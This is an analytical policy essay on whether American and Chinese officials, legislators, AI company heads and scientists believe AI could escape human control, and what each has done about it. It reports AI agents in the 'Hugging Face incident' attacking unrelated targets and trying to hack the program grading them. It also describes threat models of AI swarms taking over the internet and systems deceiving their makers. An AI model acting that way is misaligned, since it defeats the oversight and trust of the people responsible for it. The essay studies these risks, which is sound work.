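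An auditor can find that a company's controls are weak, but the companies accepted no limit on how capable their models may become or how fast they may improve. Trump could therefore sign on to all of these terms and still believe that whoever wins the AI race will prevail overall.

The administration has also been wary of binding itself to other countries. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, spoke at a summit in India about what the White House called "the rejection of global governance" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). This makes a broad treaty unlikely while Trump is in office, but it does not rule out a deal with China, since two governments could agree on mutual restraint without a global body.

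### Federal agencies and Congress

The security agencies' views are harder to establish, partly because the most relevant process is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI models. Three months later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials check if a model might resist its makers, or check only if it would help hackers and terrorists.

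The government has shown that it will hold back an American product. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This is the most forceful American measure of the year, and it must have cost Anthropic money. But withdrawing finished models for three weeks does not slow work on the next ones, and a government worried only about foreign hackers could have taken the same step.

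House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called on 13 September for "decisive action" to slow AI development and protect the American people. He has more power than most legislators who have spoken about the subject, though his party was then in the minority. In the remarks ABC News quoted, he did not specify which danger he wanted to protect people from.

Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, had come much closer to the argument a year earlier. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, she asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question addressed the kind of loss of control the argument depends on, and it included American developers among the possible causes. However, it was a question to witnesses and didn't commit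 anyone to a policy.

Two bills imply a similar view. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence itself, along with systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Because the ban would apply to American companies, it implies that its sponsors consider superintelligence dangerous even when Americans build it.

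That makes one legislator who has raised the point explicitly and four more whose bills imply it. These are only the clearest cases among Congress's 535 voting members, so the count is a minimum. The legislators' lack of power over the decision matters more than their small number. Congress has not passed the Sanders-Casar bill, and a ban would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

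### What the heads of AI companies want

The most detailed warnings come from people building the technology. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he had concluded that investing in safety was not enough and that AI companies had to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable group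 with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a lasting network under its control, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also refuses to treat the incident as one company's mistake. Anthropic has had similar but milder failures, and he wants every leading developer to act as if the agents had been its own. The head of an American AI company is thus saying that American AI could escape its makers, a belief Trump does not express in his remarks.

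Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argues, the models themselves can teach researchers what goes wrong, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
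- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step would need China's participation. Without it, Amodei argues, the American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects the Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He fears that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

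Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, finds a contradiction in how Amodei worries that American AI might escape but assumes that Chinese AI will obey the state that owns it. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's passage covers both a Chinese system that escapes and one that obeys. The passage is weaker where it contrasts careful Americans with careless Chinese. That contrast resembles the belief of Grace's runner on thin ice that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own account of the Hugging Face agents.

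Amodei's position resembles the trust dilemma. He would slow down further if China verifiably did the same, and would keep going if it did not. His offer to use up the American lead is weaker evidence of fear than it may seem, because a confident leader can pause without much fear of its own AI, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same doubt about Anthropic, which was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. A slowdown might suit such a company even if its fears are genuine. Self-interest explains support for a slowdown less well when it comes from competitors who would rather catch up. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders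 join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei had asked Washington for an exemption from competition law so that the companies could coordinate, but Altman thought they could start without one. He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Older company policies focused on releasing finished models (Constantin, 2026). The change matters because a dangerous model can do harm while its makers are still testing it, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

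Altman went further than Amodei on China in one sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Taken literally, this means that a rival's speed does not excuse one's own. But Altman did not say that OpenAI would stop if a Chinese company kept going, and he has insisted that pacing does not mean stopping.

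Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This is the clearest statement by any American company head that having no superintelligence would be better than having an uncontrolled one. But it doesn't compare the risk of losing control with the risk of a Chinese victory, and a leader who holds this view could still accept a considerable risk of the first to prevent the second.

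Not every company head talks this way. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which Rendall and colleagues cite as part of the race narrative. He also signed the accord in September.

The companies have acted on some of their statements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, but the delay was short, and by December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the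 shift towards safety will have a cost.

Other evidence suggests that AI companies are favoring speed over caution. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding that month. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a draft prospectus that also set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. The warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose every serious risk it can think of.

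Some of their employees are much more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused both of behaving irresponsibly and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. A leading safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. In July, employees of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. People like these warn executives and politicians, but they do not set the pace of development.

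### Public opinion

Many Americans share some of this unease. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity".

The second question is closer to the subject here, but neither result shows what respondents would want the government to do if China kept racing. People who find the pace too fast may also be thinking of ordinary concerns. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties worry about what data centres do to farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Such discontent could push politicians to slow development even if none of them believed that AI might escape control, so it isn't evidence of what they believe.

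### Who believes it and who decides

Applied to the main statements of 2026, the four questions give the following picture.

| Speaker or text | Loss described | American AI as a source of danger? | Authority | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's September remarks | China overtakes the United States | No | Can commit the government | Support for fast development |
| White House accord | Misaligned models, hacking, weapons | Yes, but repairable | Signed by the president, voluntary | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December |
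| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence itself | Yes | Two votes in Congress | A bill that has not passed |
| Amodei | AI outruns human control | Yes, though he expects China to be more careless | Runs one company | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman | Surrender of human control | Yes | Run one company | Safety cases, a delayed launch |

The belief is strongest among safety researchers and the heads of some leading companies. A few legislators appear to share it. Trump rejects it in public, and Vance acknowledges risks without saying whether an uncontrollable American system is one of them. Both men may think differently in private, but the administration's policy is consistent with what Trump says. The administration has accepted audits, reviews of new models and one temporary withdrawal, none of which requires the United States to give up any of its lead.

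Unlike the legislators, the company heads could slow their laboratories' work tomorrow without asking the president, and American superintelligence, if anyone builds it, will probably come from one of those laboratories. They have begun to slow down in small ways. But Amodei will not slow down by more than the American lead over China unless China slows down too, and he cannot negotiate with Beijing. Only the government can do that, and the president says that the feared events "won't happen".

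## What Chinese officials and Party texts say about losing control

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told a conference in Shanghai that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). Four months later the Party's theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The two statements do not prove that Beijing has the fear that Trump rejects in public. The second comes from an essayist rather than a head of state, and the Chinese word for losing control is even looser than the English phrase.

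### Who can speak for Beijing

Xi's own speeches and the decisions of the Party's Central Committee carry the most weight, because officials at every level have to act on them. Outsiders usually see only a summary of what Xi says in closed meetings, written by the state news agency to convey what the Party wants people to know. Premiers, vice-premiers and ambassadors can state the government's position, but they often do so before foreign audiences, where a warning about AI also serves diplomacy. Technical standards have less authority and duller wording, but they can still be revealing because engineers have to work from them.

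Party journals such as *Qiushi* (Seeking Truth), the Central Committee's theory journal, rank lower. *Qiushi*'s editors are unlikely to print anything the leadership rejects, but an essay there doesn't commit the government to a policy. Scholars at think tanks have more freedom but less influence. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes meetings where some of them discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks with American experts. These scholars can report their colleagues' worries but can't make commitments.

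Chinese commentators repeat a leader's phrases almost word for word, which helps readers distinguish the leadership's views from the commentators' own. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He used nearly the same list in Shanghai in July 2026. It appeared a week later in a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, and again in the journal's essay in November. The list has Xi's authority even when a commentator repeats it, unlike statements found only in commentaries.

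English-speaking readers also depend on whoever chooses the quotations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected statements that make a deal with China look possible. Its selection leaves out what Xi told the Politburo about winning.

### The many meanings of *shikong*

The Chinese word for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), which people also use for a skidding car or an epidemic. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, the July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong applies the word both to an event that people recovered from and to one that, by definition, they could not. The first is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who bursts out of the room and searches the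 teacher's office for the answers. The second is the complete loss of control to which the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance when he spoke in Shanghai in 2025.

Researchers sometimes use "loss of control" more narrowly. Tsinghua AIIG, a university institute for AI governance, links it to highly autonomous systems that have shown tendencies to deceive people and copy themselves. The argument that shared fear could check the race depends on a meaning close to this one.

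*Shikong* can also refer to a failure of regulation. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2025, uses the word for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that the authorities can no longer control. The danger here comes from the people who obtain the knowledge, and the AI may be doing exactly what they ask.

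The opposite term, *kekong* or "controllable", is similarly ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi called for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". In the same speech he wanted Chinese chips and basic software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning that no foreign supplier can cut China off. Someone searching the speech for worries about control would therefore find one passage about the behaviour of AI and another about dependence on countries such as the United States.

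### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

Chinese diplomats were talking about losing control of AI before most American officials had said anything on the subject. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", in the translation that MIRI quotes. He seems to have been worried about how AI itself might behave, since a stop button would be no use against a terrorist with a chatbot. But he didn't say which country's AI might get out of control, and his speech didn't commit his government to anything.

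That October the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and supports an international institution within the UN framework to govern it. It doesn't describe an AI system defeating its makers. A UN institution would give China and its partners more say than a group of rich democracies would, so Beijing had a reason to propose one whether or not it feared AI.

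In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Central Committee adopted a decision on reform that calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Few Chinese texts have more authority, and the instruction applies to AI developed in China. But it is one clause in a very long document, among measures for public and network security, and it could apply to censorship and fraud prevention as easily as to misaligned AI. A month later, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities. It was still entangled with geopolitical competition and technological progress, Sheehan (2024) added in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*.

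Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to criticising the race itself. At Davos in January 2025 he warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. China is one of the competing countries, so his warning leaves open the possibility that it could help cause the disaster. He did not say what the disaster would be.

The Politburo's study session that April, its first on AI since 2018, shows how the leadership ranks its concerns when it talks to its own officials. Xinhua summarises Xi's speech in six paragraphs, one of which deals with risk. Xi called both the risks and the opportunities "unprecedented", and asked for laws, ethical rules and monitoring. Other paragraphs cover chips, data, industry and training. Xi also told officials what they must do to "win superiority in the field of AI".

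The last phrase sounds like a declaration that China is racing, though translators differ over how strongly to translate it. Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, reported the session for the state newspaper *China Daily* under a line about "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge". A company can have a competitive edge without driving every rival out of business. Xi plainly wanted China to do better than others at AI, but the summary doesn't mention superintelligence, lasting dominance over the United States, or the possibility that an AI system might act against the country that built it.

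The Safety Governance Framework is the most technical and most specific of these texts. Its list of future dangers includes AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and contends with people for control. Framework 2.0 made preventing *shikong* one of its principles. A committee of specialists in cybersecurity standards wrote the framework mainly for Chinese developers and users, so it treats Chinese AI as a possible source of the danger, much as the Sanders-Casar bill does for American AI. However, the framework is guidance that companies may ignore, and the committee has no say over how fast China develops AI.

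### From Xi's speech to the *Qiushi* essay

Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 gave the subject more authority than any earlier text. Besides the line about forestalling loss of control, he asked for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". MIRI presents this as a warning that AI could escape its makers, which is a reasonable reading because Xi mentions misuse separately. But in the quoted passages he doesn't say how bad an escape would be or whether it could happen in China. According to Zhong, the speech made four main points, and openness and innovation came before safety.

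Zhong's own commentary, a week later, turns a warning about control into a criticism of the other side. Zhong accepts that a capable system could do harm without malice, through hundreds or thousands of small steps that each look safe. Zhong then faults the European Union for regulating too heavily and the United States for caring too little about safety, citing the Hugging Face incident as proof of American laxity. Amodei draws the reverse contrast, expecting Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are preventing. Zhong's answer to the danger is better governance and "absolutely not" a refusal to develop AI.

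On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. A law would be a stronger signal than a speech because it would bind Chinese companies and might cost them money. Life-cycle standards could also cover the training of new models, when a dangerous system might first misbehave. But so far this is only an announcement, and the standards might deal mostly with fraud, privacy or forbidden content.

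The strongest language so far appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced agents already seem to keep evolving by themselves, so regulators must keep up with a technology that never stops changing. Qing then warns of fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgement into a wider conflict. The article adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

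According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The same post reports two reasons for caution. Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for an intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so Qing may not have meant machines that rapidly build better machines.

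In either reading, the misaligned goals make clear that the danger is AI that defeats its makers. Qing also writes that such dangers cross borders and that no country can contain them alone, so the builder would presumably suffer too. Qing never says that a Chinese laboratory might be the builder, though nothing in the essay excludes that. The essay's authority is harder to judge, because the byline gives no post or institution and the sentence about survival doesn't appear in the passages that Qing quotes from Xi. The editors evidently stood by the sentence. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), a reprint of the essay's first part on the journal's website, repeated it on 27 November.

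Qing's remedies are mild compared with the essay's warnings. Qing wants red lines that nobody may cross, but also room for companies to experiment, and does not suggest slowing development. The essay says export controls by "certain countries" have eroded trust between the great powers and made joint risk assessment difficult. To rebuild trust, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the danger to human survival until last. The essay ends by comparing AI to a swift horse that people must learn to ride, a more hopeful image than Zhang Jun's.

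| Text | Kind of loss | Chinese AI as a possible source? | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Unclear | Not stated | Foreign ministry, announced by Xi | Proposals for UN governance |
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Safety or security in general | Implied | Central Committee | Promised supervision |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks, not specified | Implied | Party leader | Calls for laws and monitoring |
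| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Includes AI that contends for control | Implied | Technical committee | Voluntary guidance |
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | AI no longer under human control | Not stated | Party leader | Calls for warning and emergency systems |
| Planning agency, 2026 | Unclear | Implied | Government agency | Legislation promised |
| *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | AI threatens human survival | Not excluded | Party journal | No call to slow down |

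A technical committee and an essayist describe the danger most clearly, while Xi, who has the power to act, speaks in more general terms. None of the texts says that losing control would be worse than losing to the United States, so none indicates what value Chinese leaders put on C. No row records a capability that China has given up.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Many American arguments rest on the assumption that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and that its leaders expect to dominate the world if they succeed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubts both claims. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote his conclusion, add that some of those who tell the story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat.

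Much of the lobbying comes from companies that would benefit from a race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces several years of similar appeals by technology executives. Their claims could still be true despite being self-interested, so the motives of American lobbyists are not evidence of what Chinese leaders want.

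China's actions are better evidence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". A secret programme would leave little trace in speeches, but the most capable Chinese companies have been releasing their models openly. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on the state of AI and its governance, describes how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu released the full weights of their latest models that summer. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, can run the model, including Americans. Releasing them can help a company that is behind win customers, but it would be a strange choice for a country secretly racing for lasting dominance.

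Zhou does write about fierce competition for the "commanding heights" of future development, and is pleased that the gap with American models is shrinking, but the prize here is economic. In the essay *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A country can win that contest without building the most powerful model. Fudan CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) suggests that China could be first to spread AI through industry and society at scale, even if the most powerful model comes from elsewhere. The scholars in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* see the same priority in government spending, which they say goes to wider access to computing and data instead of "handpicked AGI champions".

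Spending figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Fudan CGAIG reports that private investment in AI is about 23 times as large in the United States as in China. If Chinese leaders thought the first country to reach superintelligence would take everything, they might do more to close that gap. But the figure omits state funding, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy.

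Some of the people who deny that China is racing have interests at stake too. Xiao Qian, in *Beyond the AI Race*, calls the race narrative misleading and argues that it makes speed the priority and cooperation on risk politically difficult. Xiao works at a Tsinghua University think tank, and China would gain if Americans stopped thinking in terms of a race and relaxed their export controls. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, calls the fear that China would press ahead if America slowed down "complete BS". He has also written about this with Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology whom Rendall and colleagues cite, so the two are not wholly independent sources.

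In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo wrote in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew the American theory that the first to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. Chinese companies have since become more ambitious.

In autumn 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He said AI would "march toward ASI" and described systems that surpass human intelligence and keep improving themselves. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, he lists cures for disease, cleaner energy and interstellar travel among the benefits. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression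 that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's public statements are a clear exception.

Wu was describing a company's roadmap, not a state programme, and he had cloud computing to sell. But companies would build a Chinese superintelligence, just as they would an American one, and they don't have to wait for the Politburo to believe in it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. It treats this as evidence against a winner-take-all race, since leading models soon have close substitutes. A leader in Beijing could instead conclude that first place is now within reach.

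### Restraint without fear

The evidence fits a government that wants to be strong in AI and takes some of the risks seriously, but does not organise its policy around superintelligence. Such a government isn't racing to build superintelligence first, but fear has little to do with that. This is especially clear from its willingness to let companies release open models. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so a government that expected the next model to escape control would be very unlikely to let companies give it away, while one that regards current models as useful tools has no reason to object.

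Chinese commentators often treat the deepest fears about AI as foreign news. In September 2026 *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, reported the warnings of three Anthropic researchers under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning" from the United States (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026*). When Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model, Li Yan, an official at a leading state think tank, stressed the concentration of power in a few technology giants and the rivalry it could cause (*AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, 2026). One exception is *Superintelligence development* (2026), which China Daily published in February. Interviewed by a commentator from the Party's main newspaper, the AI scientist Zeng Yi argued for caution under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

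The Chinese public puts little pressure on the government to be more afraid of AI. More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, according to survey figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The magazine cautions that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may be embracing AI partly out of fear of being left behind.

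A government that is indifferent to winning and one that fears losing control may both hold back for a while, but they would respond differently to news. The model by Roussel and colleagues illustrates this for two equally capable countries, with the settings used earlier. Suppose a government thinks that the loser of a safe race would miss only 30 per cent of the prize (W = 0.3), and that losing control would destroy the prize but do no further harm (C = 0). It gets 0.85 from pausing alongside a cautious rival and 0.82 from racing alone, so it holds back even without much fear. If it then decides that the winner would take everything (W = 1), the value of pausing falls to 0.50 and that of racing alone only to 0.69, so it races. It would now hold back only if C rose above 1.6.

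A government that is merely indifferent is also a poor partner for an agreement. It has no reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent something it doesn't expect to happen. It might not slow down even if the United States did. Its companies could keep closing the gap at their usual pace, and American leaders might mistake this for an all-out effort to win.

Several things could end the indifference. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold. Triolo imagines a more sudden change, in which Beijing concludes that American companies are close to AGI and takes action against Taiwan, where most of their advanced chips are made. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that China needs to be made "properly scared", and two months later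 the *Qiushi* essay suggested that some people in the Party already were. But evidence that superintelligence is frighteningly close would also give Beijing reason to think it might win the race.

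## Joint declarations by Chinese and Western scientists

Officials in Washington and Beijing mostly speak of losing control of AI in general terms. Scientists from the two countries have been more specific, and they have signed joint declarations since October 2023. These declarations describe an AI system that escapes control as a danger to everyone, including its makers. Almost nothing either government has published comes as close to the shared belief that would be needed to restrain a race. The scientists can't slow a national AI programme themselves, so their influence depends largely on whether officials listen to them and how many of their colleagues agree.

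### The dialogues from Ditchley to London

The best-known and vaguest warning is a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Roussel and colleagues list among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The sentence doesn't mention losing control of AI, so a person who worried only about terrorists with engineered viruses could have signed it. It also doesn't specify what governments should do.

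Five meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have gone much further. Bengio convened the first with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The counts below cover the first four meetings and come from the lists of names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

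| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Misuse and escape from human control |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 | Emergency plans and proof of safety |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | AI that deceives its makers |

More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and some of them signed a statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. The signatories saw "a serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to register the most capable models, monitor large data centres and "rein in reckless competition".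 They also said that any AI system that crossed an agreed red line must be shut down at once, along with every copy.

In Beijing the signatories decided where those lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
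- help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its designers or regulators about any of the above

Only the weapons rule is mainly about misuse by people. Two years later, OpenAI's agents came close to breaking the cyberattack rule when they attacked Hugging Face, though they did little damage.

The rule on self-improvement has become awkward for some of its signatories. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed in Beijing. His chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, where the group wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross such lines. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model seems to break the rule. But the rule is too loose to slow anyone down, because Zhipu could answer that its own managers have approved the plan, and American companies that use AI to build better AI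 could say the same.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, also asked states to make safety an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". This request is practical because the two governments could share safety research without first agreeing to stop racing, but for the same reason it does not restrain the race. In the longer term, the signatories wanted a stronger measure, an international system to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

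By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the scientists could cite experiments. They wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' summary, they called for rigorous testing before and after release, and for red lines that outsiders could verify. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, told readers of the Chinese news site Huanqiu that systems more intelligent than people might escape control or fall into criminal hands. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the signatories, doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, so a person can accept the danger without believing that such a race is under way.

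The emphasis changed in the London statement of April 2026, which is nearly all about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints it in both languages. The signatories expected terrorists and lone criminals to gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year, and they wanted the United States and China in particular to coordinate against this. They asked for binding agreements that could delay the release of models with dangerous hacking skills. The statement mentions loss of control only in its last paragraph, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

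The two governments may find this agenda easier to accept. Neither wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, and helping to prevent that wouldn't require slowing its research. But a government could therefore adopt every recommendation from London and continue racing.

### Two petitions about the pace of development

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, is the only one of these texts that asks for a ban on superintelligence itself. More than 800 people signed it at first, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that it later had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. Lifting the ban would require broad agreement among scientists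 and "strong public buy-in".

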